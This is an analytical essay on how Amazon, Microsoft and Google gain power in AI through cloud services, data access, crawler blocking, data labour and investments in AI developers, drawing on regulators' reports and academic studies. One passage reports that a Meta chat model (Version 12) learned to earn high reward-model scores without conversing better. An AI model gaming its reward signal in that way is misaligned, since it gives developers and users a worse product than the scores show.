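Luitse, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, used archived product pages, company blogs, press releases and industry reports to trace how Amazon, Microsoft and Google built up their AI services between January 2017 and April 2021. Luitse argues that the three companies tried to gain infrastructural power through vertical integration, complementary innovation and abstraction.

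Vertical integration means that one company supplies several layers of the stack and makes them work together. By April 2021, Amazon's SageMaker had tools for labelling data, training a model, checking it for bias, deploying it and monitoring its accuracy. A developer could do all of this without leaving Amazon's cloud, and Amazon managed more and more of the stages.

In complementary innovation, a company adapts its core technology to new industries, and other businesses often build on it. Amazon turned the technology that monitored equipment in its warehouses into Monitron, a service it sold to manufacturers. Amazon and Google offered language tools trained on health data. Each new service gave another industry a reason to bring its data to the provider's cloud.

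Abstraction packages complicated operations into simple commands. With Microsoft's Machine Learning Designer, customers who can't program can build a model by dragging blocks on a screen. But they can't change the code inside the blocks, and they have to run the finished model on a particular Azure service. Luitse considers abstraction a form of power because customers depend on parts they can't inspect. The same packaging also makes the tool useful to businesses without programmers, so the example shows a trade-off more clearly than a harm.

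In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) studied the same three clouds more broadly. They use "Big AI" to mean AI's structural dependence on Big Tech's infrastructure, resources and investments. In January 2023 they used programs to copy every product page linked from the companies' product directories, and they analysed the pages in May. Because they copied the pages in January, they missed the AI products that all three companies launched that spring, after the success of ChatGPT.

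They found 852 offerings and sorted them by hand.

| Category | Offerings |
|---|---|
| Application development and integration | 273 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 240 |
| Data and analytics, mostly AI and machine learning (86) | 115 |
| Security and compliance | 88 |
| Industry-specific products | 82 |
| Other | 54 |

AI and machine learning accounted for only a tenth of the offerings, but van der Vlist and colleagues found "AI", "machine learning" or similar words in the documentation for 49.2 percent of Google's products, 36.8 percent of Microsoft's and 9 percent of Amazon's. They conclude that AI had changed from a separate product line into an ordinary component of cloud computing.

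To map the links between products, the researchers searched each page for the names of other products, leaving out menus and footers, and drew a line between two products when one's page mentioned the other. Google's network centred on its AI products and on BigQuery, a service for storing and analysing large amounts of data. The instructions for Vertex AI, Google's main platform for building models, explain how to bring in data from BigQuery and use other Google services for labelling and training, so a developer who follows them will soon be using several Google products.

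Van der Vlist and colleagues also studied pages aimed at particular industries, such as health care, banking and car manufacturing. Amazon's marketplace was the product these pages named most often. In June 2023 the three marketplaces together had about 79,000 listings. The study lists 39,857 for Azure and 32,987 for Amazon, but its percentages match these totals only if the two are swapped. Amazon had 4,080 listings that mentioned AI, about twice as many as Microsoft. One was for a system that turns any video source into an AI-enabled camera for the police. The researchers argue that the companies have dual power because they own the computing and control the marketplaces where others sell AI products that run on it.

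Van der Vlist and colleagues trust technical documentation more than advertising because mistakes in documentation would cause problems for developers. This is a good reason to believe the products exist and work together as described, but it doesn't show how many customers use them together. A link between two pages may only mean that the products are compatible. The word counts are also a poor measure of dependence. Amazon had the lowest percentage of the three companies in those counts but the largest cloud business, with about 32 percent of the market in 2023, compared with 22 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Google.

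Luitse acknowledges that company documents are self-serving and that the actual terms of control are probably hidden in contracts. Both studies therefore offer good evidence of what the companies built and whom they hoped to attract. Their conclusion that customers are locked in is inferred from the products' design and earlier research, because neither measured how much customers would have to pay to leave.

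### How often customers leave

The CMA's investigation found that fewer than 1 percent of UK cloud customers change provider in a year. Using several clouds at once is more common, but small and medium-sized customers seldom do it, and large customers generally still keep most of their spending with one provider.

Many customers thought that the costs of switching or adding a second cloud outweighed the benefits. The low rate of switching may also reflect satisfaction, since the CMA heard praise for the providers' quality and innovation. But Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital in cloud services for several years, which is hard to explain if rivals could easily win their customers. To illustrate the stakes, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5 percent above those in a well-functioning market, UK customers would be paying about £500 million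 a year too much. This is not an estimate of actual overcharging.

For cloud computing in general, the high returns support Durand's comparison with a toll more than Morozov's with a supplier of machinery. They are weaker evidence about AI. The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud computing and played a limited part in customers' choice of provider. Few customers rent large numbers of AI chips, and most of these customers develop models. Some can bargain with more than one cloud provider. Anthropic, for instance, has used both Google and Amazon.

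Renting also allows some companies to start that otherwise couldn't. In 2023 one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $300,000 to $400,000, not including the building, electricity or staff needed to run it. A start-up that rents can try an idea for a small fraction of that sum and stop if nobody wants the product. The CMA considered whether credits harmed competition, since small cloud providers can't match those offered by the largest three. It concluded that credits weren't harming competition at the time but could if they became larger. It reached a similar conclusion about discounts for committed spending, because rivals could still compete against them profitably.

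This weakens the critics' account of the first stage, but the CMA did find that egress fees and incompatible technology cause harm by making it harder to leave, and that Microsoft's licensing terms also cause harm.

The obstacles have shrunk somewhat since then. In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft told the CMA that they would remove egress fees for UK customers who switch providers and lower them for those who use several clouds. Microsoft had already abolished the fees worldwide for customers who switch, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Both companies also promised products that connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA considered it too early to tell whether customers would gain much real choice.

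On 8 December 2026, the European Commission made Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds the first to come under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for companies that act as gatekeepers. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for customers to switch, and that the companies' large investments in AI reinforce this. Neither cloud had met the law's usual numerical thresholds, partly because cloud companies sell mainly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count.

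### Who owns the computing that others rent

*Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts the three largest cloud providers' share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 67 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up slightly from about 65 percent in 2023. Their order hasn't changed. Kirkwood's article, which cites slightly lower estimates, gives Amazon around 28 percent of the market, Microsoft 21 and Google 14. But the gap between them is closing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points in the year to the third quarter, while Amazon lost three. Google Cloud's sales grew by 103 percent.

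These shifts could have happened without customers leaving Amazon. Spending on cloud infrastructure rose from $143 billion in the second quarter to $168 billion in the third, and in a market growing that fast, a company can gain share by winning new business even if its rivals keep all their customers. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter. Newcomers can evidently become large providers, though both companies had access to enormous capital.

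Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Not all of these will serve cloud customers, since Meta, for example, has no large cloud business. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that spending on this scale may deter new rivals, because a newcomer could not recover most of the money if it failed and because larger providers have lower average costs. It also accepts that the investment can benefit customers. More data centres could make computing cheaper to rent for years while leaving very few companies able to build them.

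The cloud companies depend on other companies in turn. When Nvidia's best chips were scarce in 2023, the company gave preferential access to smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, partly to create competition for the three largest, which were designing or planning their own chips. Microsoft then signed a deal, potentially worth billions of dollars, to use CoreWeave's chips. Nvidia relied on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its chips.

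### Countries that rent

Governments can come to depend on a foreign cloud provider in much the same way as start-ups do. Kirkwood reports that a worldwide Microsoft outage disrupted government services, health care, schools and policing from 12 to 14 November 2026. An outage shows how many organisations rely on one company at the time, but not whether they could switch to another if they had longer to do so.

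In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) assess a country's control over AI computing by asking how much AI compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. If Amazon fills a data centre in Germany with Nvidia chips, the computing is on German territory, but American companies own the data centre and supply the chips. Ownership matters because American law can require a company to hand over data wherever it is stored, and chips matter because the US government can restrict their export.

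Hawkins and colleagues applied these questions to nine public clouds that cover about 70 percent of the world market. They counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of these regions had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment to train models, while most countries had no regions with AI chips. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty*, which cites a count of 34 countries from the same university, adds that most of these countries rely on a few foreign companies for their clouds or chips.

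A region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand, so counting regions doesn't measure capacity. The count also leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use and national supercomputers that researchers can use without a commercial cloud. The study is therefore better evidence of where a business can rent AI computing, and from whom, than of how much each country has.

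In Europe, the main gap is in ownership. Large American providers had 65 percent of the European cloud market in 2024, while European providers had 15 percent, according to figures Kirkwood cites. European companies such as OVHcloud still matter within the region, and Hawkins and colleagues note that European governments are trying to support them. Brookings (2026) doubts that countries can become fully independent, because a few suppliers control essential inputs at every level, from minerals and energy to models. It recommends that countries work out where they are most dependent and spread their purchases among several suppliers and allies.

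The large companies have also begun to sell sovereignty as a product. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer to governments that worry about foreign control. These products can give a country more say over where its data are stored and its models run, but they often leave it dependent on the companies in a different way. A health ministry that moves its records into a Microsoft data centre at home would still need Microsoft's software to use them.

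## How companies gather and fence off data

Critical scholars often list data alongside compute as a source of Big Tech's power. A company needs data to train its model even if it can rent all the chips it wants, but how it gets that data depends heavily on the kind. For example, anyone can download an old web page, but only Google has the full logs of Google searches.

### Four kinds of data

The model behind the hotel chatbot was first trained on public web text. Developers collect such text with crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, or download a ready-made collection. The largest public collection comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. Training accounted for nearly 80 percent of AI crawlers' activity in 2025, according to *The crawl-to-click gap* by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic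 for many websites. Website owners can block crawlers but can't recall copies already made. Developers can usually find a substitute for a page about hotel etiquette, but they can't use old articles as a substitute for this morning's news.

Platform data is data that a company collects while people use its service for something else, such as a booking site's reviews, prices and cancelled reservations. The company can keep others out with logins, technical limits and contract terms. *Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures*, a set of draft notes on competition in AI, gives Google's position in search, Meta's in social media and Amazon's in shopping as examples. Platform data is the hardest kind to replace, because a rival would have to attract millions of users of its own. Couldry and Mejias's idea of data colonialism also fits platform data better than it fits other kinds.

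Once the chatbot is running, it produces usage data on what guests ask, which answers they rate highly and where they give up. The contracts determine whether the hotels, the chatbot company or the model's developer may keep this data, and outsiders seldom see it. There are some public substitutes, such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that researchers gathered by running their own website on top of OpenAI's service. Such a general collection probably contains little about hotels.

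Developers also buy or make training data. They pay people to write good answers, rank the model's attempts or set problems, and they have models generate text for other models to learn from. Developers can keep this data secret, although a rival may train on the finished model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anyone with enough money can also commission similar data. According to *Data Focus and Control*, scraped text is mostly useful for the first stage of training, while usage data and data made for training matter more in the later stages, when developers adjust the model to give the answers people want.

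### Where the feedback loop can fail

Verdegem's loop, in which users produce data and the data attract more users, comes from research on platforms and now appears in research on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, lists it as one cause of concentration in the market for general-purpose AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that the loop will produce winner-takes-most markets, but also notes that cheap AI tools let small firms enter those markets. It leaves open which effect is stronger.

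The loop works only if the company is allowed to keep the records, the records show how to improve the model, and users care enough about the improvement to switch.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that Meta's researchers used to improve the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They collected users' conversations, filtered out identifying details and trained a new version. They then typically gave it to a random tenth of users for a week while another tenth kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased use. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how heavily they used them when they did.

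Version 12 was the exception. Nie and colleagues had trained a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, then trained the chat model to earn high scores from it. Version 12 got better at earning those scores but not at conversation. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7 percent of the time on conversations from internal testers. After the release, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent.

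The seven successes don't show how much users' records helped, because each new version also benefited from paid ratings and changes in training method. Nie and colleagues found the records noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five signals, including emoji reactions and written complaints, but used only two to select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs up. They relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. They were also trying to increase use, and a reply that keeps somebody chatting isn't necessarily better.

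Users' complaints can nevertheless help a model fix problems it would have missed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had objected to in real conversations, both with and without the users' feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 70 percent of cases without the feedback and 89 percent with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26 to 53 percent. An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

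The judge was much more reliable in a second test, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers. Feedback then raised the success rate by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 35 for the smaller. If this pattern holds generally, feedback helps the company with the strongest model least, which would weaken the loop for whichever company is ahead. Both tests involved revising a single answer, and training the next model on feedback may work less well. Many complaints also don't apply to other users. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan has revealed a preference, not an error in the first recipe.

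The feedback loop looks more useful for narrow products that need constant correction. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which staff recorded, during live conversations, which suggested answer they preferred and what information was missing. Feeding these notes into training cut the time between updates from months to weeks. A hotel chatbot could improve in the same way whenever cancellation rules change. But the benefit might go to the small company that runs the chatbot rather than to the developer of the general model.

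### Free datasets from a few institutions

Institutions can gain influence even from data they give away. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or images with known answers, and a field tends to work on whatever its benchmarks measure. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined who had made the datasets that machine-learning researchers were using.

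In June 2021 Koch and colleagues downloaded Papers With Code, a public catalogue created by researchers at Facebook. They assigned each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses. They also calculated a Gini coefficient for each research task, such as face recognition. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and approaches 1 if they use only one. The median was 0.60 in 2020, and after allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015. Concentration increased more slowly in language tasks, if it increased at all.

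Universities, governments and companies all produced the dominant datasets, so these figures don't measure Big Tech's share. The institutions also didn't necessarily shut anybody out. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that when a rich institution pays for a dataset, others can take part more easily. They worry that the same few institutions also shape which questions researchers ask, although they did not test this. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets got all their funding from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

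The study predates ChatGPT. For developers of language models, the main change since then has been in access to the web itself.

### Websites turn the crawlers away

Since the mid-1990s, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. The file is only a request, but in 2025 tests the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, studied the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of training text. They sampled the roughly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text and another 10,000 chosen at random. They used the Internet Archive's old copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

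In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the text came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the main AI developers or web archives. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose in a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and among the news sites in that group, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. Most of the change came soon after OpenAI and Google announced the names sites could use to block their AI crawlers. Terms of service restricted far more of the text, about 45 percent in C4, but most crawlers don't follow them.

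A site that blocked only OpenAI counted as restricted, so these totals overstate what any one company lost. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti later checked the million most-visited websites. The table shows how much of each sample was closed to each crawler. The 2024 figures are for text and the 2025 figures are for websites, so a lower figure in 2025 doesn't mean that sites reopened.

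| Crawler | Text from C4's largest sources, April 2024 | Top million websites, August–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for training | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic, for training | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Google, for AI training | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google Search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

In 2024 OpenAI was blocked far more than its rivals, but in the 2025 sample AI developers were blocked at similar rates. Ready-made lists of crawlers may be one reason. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) found that in one large sample, nearly two thirds of the sites that refused Google's AI training did so through a list that Cloudflare maintains. Cloudflare also blocks crawlers outright, including those that would ignore a site's refusal. It introduced automatic blocking and a scheme for charging crawlers in July 2025, and by December it had stopped 416 billion requests from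 AI bots, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*.

Most of the web is still open to AI crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, checked 569 start-ups' websites in October 2026 and found that only 3.2 percent blocked any training crawler. They sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but the result isn't surprising, because start-ups want people to find their websites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 4 percent of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar split over time, with reputable news sites extending their blocks between September 2023 and May 2025 while misinformation sites mostly did nothing.

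Longpre and colleagues warned that blocking would leave developers with older and less varied text. The evidence so far is mixed. In FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in educational quality when they used a model to score samples from the same collection.

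### Who gains from a more closed web

Blocking a crawler stops its next visit but doesn't remove earlier copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational pages, and found that over 20 percent of the text it had gathered before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 refused Common Crawl access to the same pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines a collection built from Common Crawl's archive and reports that 353,000 robots.txt files from its source sites name Common Crawl's crawler. The paper says the owners probably added the rule after the archive had copied their pages.

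A company that crawled the web early can train on pages that a newcomer can no longer fetch. This advantage is small for pages in Common Crawl, which the newcomer can also download, and larger for pages held in private copies. An early crawl does little for a company that needs recent text. *Agent-in-the-Loop* cites a 2025 test in which models that received no further training lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even when they could look things up.

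Wealthy companies can buy access to new text. The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other developers', which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. Small developers and universities can't easily afford such deals. Longpre and colleagues point out that rules aimed at commercial developers also block non-profit archives such as Common Crawl, which more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite.

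Google has a further advantage because its main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both its search engine and its AI answers. Few websites can block it, because they need to appear in Google's search results. *Google's AI advantage*, a January 2026 Cloudflare article by Palmieri and Hufnagel, reports that over two months Googlebot reached 1.76 times as many pages on Cloudflare's network as OpenAI's training crawler and 714 times as many as Common Crawl's. A count for October and November 2025, described in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*, put Google's lead over OpenAI at more than three to one. These ratios partly reflect how much each organisation tried to crawl, and Cloudflare has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for blocking crawlers.

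Since 2023, website owners have been able to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their content without losing their place in search. But they couldn't opt out of AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results, without losing search traffic. On 31 August 2026, following an order from the CMA, Google let sites everywhere opt out of these answers with no penalty in search.

Hardly any sites that block AI crawlers seem to have used the setting that stops Google from citing them. Liu followed about 22,000 sites that block AI crawlers and 180,000 that don't. After a week, Google was still citing more than 99.5 percent of the 14,871 blocking sites with full records, and by mid-November the share of sites it never cited had not risen. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu inferred withdrawals from missing citations. The result covers just eleven weeks, and some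 owners may be waiting for others to withdraw first.

Liu concludes that the old penalty was not why most of these sites had stayed in. A site that leaves loses some clicks, and Google can cite a competitor instead. Google reportedly pays about a hundred publishers for content in AI answers, but it gets most of its material free. Rivals that can't send websites as many visitors may have to pay. Google's access to the web thus depends on its audience, and a right to opt out does little to change that.

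### Srnicek's case for looking beyond data

In *Data, Compute, Labour* (2020), Srnicek argued that data were not the main source of monopoly in AI. He cited economists who doubt that more data always bring more economic value. For most purposes, a model that is right 95 percent of the time is worth little more than one that is right 94 percent. In contrast, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in a January 2026 post that "most data wins in AI," according to PPC Land.

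Srnicek thought compute and skilled labour mattered at least as much as data. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. A company with more chips can run more experiments, retrain its models sooner when the world changes, and try ideas that others won't be able to afford for years. The scarce engineers who can use such hardware well tend to go where the pay is high and the computers are large. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. These engineers make the hardware more productive, which helps the company pay for more hardware and engineers.

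Srnicek concluded that if laws made companies share data, the technology giants might collect more free data, "while everyone else trains their open data on Amazon's servers".

Spending has since moved in the direction Srnicek expected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested $73.5 billion in lasting assets in 2019. For 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company planned to invest up to about $595 billion. Competing has therefore become much more expensive, but data may still be just as important as before.

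Machine-generated data give Srnicek's argument more direct support, because they let a company turn computing into training material. Nie and colleagues had a model write several replies to each of many user prompts. If the reply that the reward model scored highest was good enough, they trained the next version on it. Some of the models that wrote replies had 405 billion parameters, although Meta served its users a cheaper one with 70 billion. A company with more chips can generate and sort more replies.

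But the reward model had learned from people's preferences, and AI judges can be poor substitutes for people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of answers in which only the answer written with the user's feedback fixed the problem. When the larger model wrote the answers, the judge chose the corrected one 34 percent of the time. A developer that used this judge to select training data would often discard the better answer.

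This problem is smaller in mathematics and programming because software can often check the result. An expert can write a task and a test for its solution, and developers can then train the model without users or raters. Nie and colleagues contrast these subjects with social chat, which has no objective test of a good reply. Writing good tasks takes skilled people's time, but a well-funded newcomer can pay for it before it has customers. This fits Srnicek's emphasis on labour better than it fits the idea that the company with the most users must win.

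Srnicek's argument is therefore convincing for the general model behind the hotel chatbot, because its developer can buy or generate much of the data it needs. The argument is less convincing for services that depend on fresh information. Even with plenty of chips and engineers, a rival to Google would struggle to persuade so many websites to give its crawler free access.

### The people who rate and label data

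In Meta's project, annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked two possible replies. They also rewrote poor replies and answered questions such as whether the model had refused a reasonable request. Some chatted with the characters and mildly challenged them to see whether they would stay in role. A reward model trained on these rankings could then score any number of new replies. A company can thus pay for a judgement once and keep using it, so it may depend heavily on its raters and still have little reason to share its profits with them.

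Pay for data labelling varies widely. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. Longpre and colleagues paid the people who labelled websites for their study $25 to $30 an hour, which they called well above industry standards. The gap doesn't measure underpayment, because the two jobs were in different labour markets, but it does show how much a company can save by choosing where to send the work.

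Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, draw on research that also counts unpaid activity as data labour, such as correcting a hotel's chatbot or writing a review that a crawler later copies. Companies obtain such data through billions of small exchanges in which people receive a free or useful service, and one person's refusal makes no difference to the model. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, its price tends towards zero unless its producers can control access to it. Vincent and colleagues therefore want these producers to bargain collectively.

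Paid raters have some bargaining power because a developer that wants new judgements has to hire people to make them. They have more of it when the task requires rare knowledge, such as advanced mathematics, than when the company can send the work to another contractor.

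## Investments and partnerships as a means of control

The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that universities and start-ups that work with Big Tech, much like data workers and website owners, help to make products that somebody else owns. She calls the largest technology companies intellectual monopolies because they keep turning knowledge that many people helped to produce into assets that only the companies own. The income from these assets is an intellectual rent.

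Rikap thinks Amazon, Microsoft and Google steer AI start-ups without owning them, using money, computing and technology that the start-ups can't get elsewhere. Hotel franchises work in a similar way. A local business runs the hotel and carries the risk, while an international chain supplies the brand and the working methods, sets the price for them and takes a share of the revenue.

### Rikap's evidence

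In *Big tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, Rikap and Lundvall (2020) describe a "corporate innovation system" of one dominant company and the suppliers, start-ups and universities that work on its projects. The dominant company sets the general direction of the research, while its partners bear much of the risk that it will fail. The company also keeps most of the resulting knowledge, a practice Rikap and Lundvall call knowledge predation.

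Their evidence comes from comparing the companies' scientific papers with their patents. Rikap reported in the online magazine Social Europe that, up to 2019, Google, Amazon and Microsoft wrote between 78 and 87 percent of their papers with outside co-authors, mostly at universities, but shared ownership of only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of their patents.

However, the papers and patents may come from different projects. A mathematician who helps to write a paper on learning theory has no obvious claim to a patent on cooling a data centre. To show that a company had taken the mathematician's knowledge, Rikap and Lundvall would have to trace particular patents to joint papers. Rivals can also read the published results. The figures do show that outside researchers hardly ever get a legal share of these companies' patents, whatever they contributed.

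Rikap later studied start-up funding in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, published by Common Wealth. She used Crunchbase, a database of investments, to find the leading investors in AI companies funded between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and February 2024. She then mapped the 150 investors that most often invested alongside others. Google ranked third by the number of AI companies it had funded, behind Techstars and Y Combinator, which specialise in very young companies. Microsoft ranked tenth. Every cluster on the map except those for health care included at least one technology giant, and Rikap concluded that the giants control most AI start-ups.

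The data don't fully support that conclusion. A list of investors doesn't show who can vote or what the contracts allow. It also treats small and large investments alike, so Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral, which the AI Now Institute puts at $16 million, counts the same as its $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

Rikap also reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI alone would account for more than half of the three companies' share, so a few large deals matter far more than the hundreds of small ones.

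Rikap's main example is OpenAI, which Microsoft began investing in in 2019 without acquiring it. Rikap thinks this was a better arrangement for Microsoft than a purchase like Google's of DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft could embed OpenAI's technology in its software ahead of rivals, and OpenAI could sell to companies such as Salesforce that would hesitate to buy from Microsoft. The investment also drew less attention from regulators than a takeover would have. Rikap writes that Microsoft pushed OpenAI to set aside more advanced models and build ChatGPT. If so, this is her clearest example of an investor steering what a developer builds.

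In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and he was back in charge of OpenAI five days after his dismissal. Microsoft had influence because it could employ OpenAI's staff and supply the computing they needed, which fits Rikap's theory of control beyond ownership. Rikap also takes the episode as proof that OpenAI was Microsoft's "satellite", but that term fits less well, because a satellite's board would be unlikely to have dismissed its chief executive without Microsoft's agreement.

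However, the theory is hard to disprove. Rikap (2024), in *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, uses it to explain why large, established companies coexist with a constant turnover of new ones, so the arrival of many AI start-ups wouldn't count against it. Rikap's 2026 book *The Rulers* adds 112 interviews at the world's largest companies. Unlike counts of papers and investments, interviews can show whether managers feel bound by an investor or supplier.

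### A hypothetical investment

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company invests $10 billion in the developer whose model runs the hotel chatbot. The deal values the developer at $50 billion, so the cloud company gets a 20 percent stake. In return, the developer promises to spend $8 billion on the company's cloud over four years. The other $2 billion pays for staff and data. If providing the computing costs the cloud company 70 cents for every dollar of sales, its cash position after four years is as follows:

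| Item | Cash |
|---|---|
| Investment in the developer | –$10.0 billion |
| Developer's payments for computing | +$8.0 billion |
| Cost of providing the computing | –$5.6 billion |
| Balance | –$7.6 billion |

The cloud company has meanwhile reported $8 billion of revenue and $2.4 billion of profit on it. It may also report a gain on its stake in the developer. In the second year, another investor pays $10 billion for a tenth of the developer, valuing it at $100 billion on paper. The cloud company's stake shrinks from 20 to 18 percent but is now worth $18 billion, $8 billion more than it cost.

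When a cloud company invests in an AI developer that then buys computing from it, critics call the arrangement circular financing, because the investor's money comes back to it as sales. The sales are real in the sense that the cloud company delivers the computing, but they are weak evidence of demand that the investor didn't fund. The rise in the developer's value may also partly reflect growth that the investment paid for.

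If hotels and other outside customers pay the developer enough by the fifth year to cover its computing costs, the cloud company has gained a large customer and a valuable stake. If they don't, the cloud company loses $2 billion of revenue a year and may have to write off $18 billion at the same time. Its cash loss can't exceed $7.6 billion unless it has built data centres that nobody else wants to rent.

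### What the contracts allowed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the legal power to see such contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff described the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums below come from public reports that the staff collected.

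| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, agreed before the second half of the investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it, and to spend $4 billion with Amazon, as much as Amazon had first invested. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another expected to recover its spending on equipment even if its partner failed, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

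The investors had several ways to influence the developers. All of them received a share of revenue and either equity or a right to profits. At least one could consult with or advise its developer, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. One contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own before it was available on its partner's cloud, or from selling substantially better models directly.

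All three cloud companies also build their own models, as the FTC pointed out when it released the report, so their partners' secrets are valuable to them. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one saw the partnership as a "bridge" until its own models caught up. One could see its partner's weekly revenue trends. Another described its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting AI's computing needs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights and the people to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

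The developers also gained a lot from the partnerships. They sometimes received much larger discounts on computing than those advertised, and they could reach businesses that already used their partner's cloud. The partnerships may also have harmed others. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't sign long contracts.

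The FTC staff's evidence is stronger than Rikap's on what investors were entitled to do, because it comes from contracts and internal documents. It is weaker on what the investors did. The staff found that companies used their consultation rights to varying degrees. The staff also blacked out many details to protect business secrets, so readers often can't tell which of the three partnerships had a particular clause. They stressed that they had done no formal legal or economic analysis of the partnerships.

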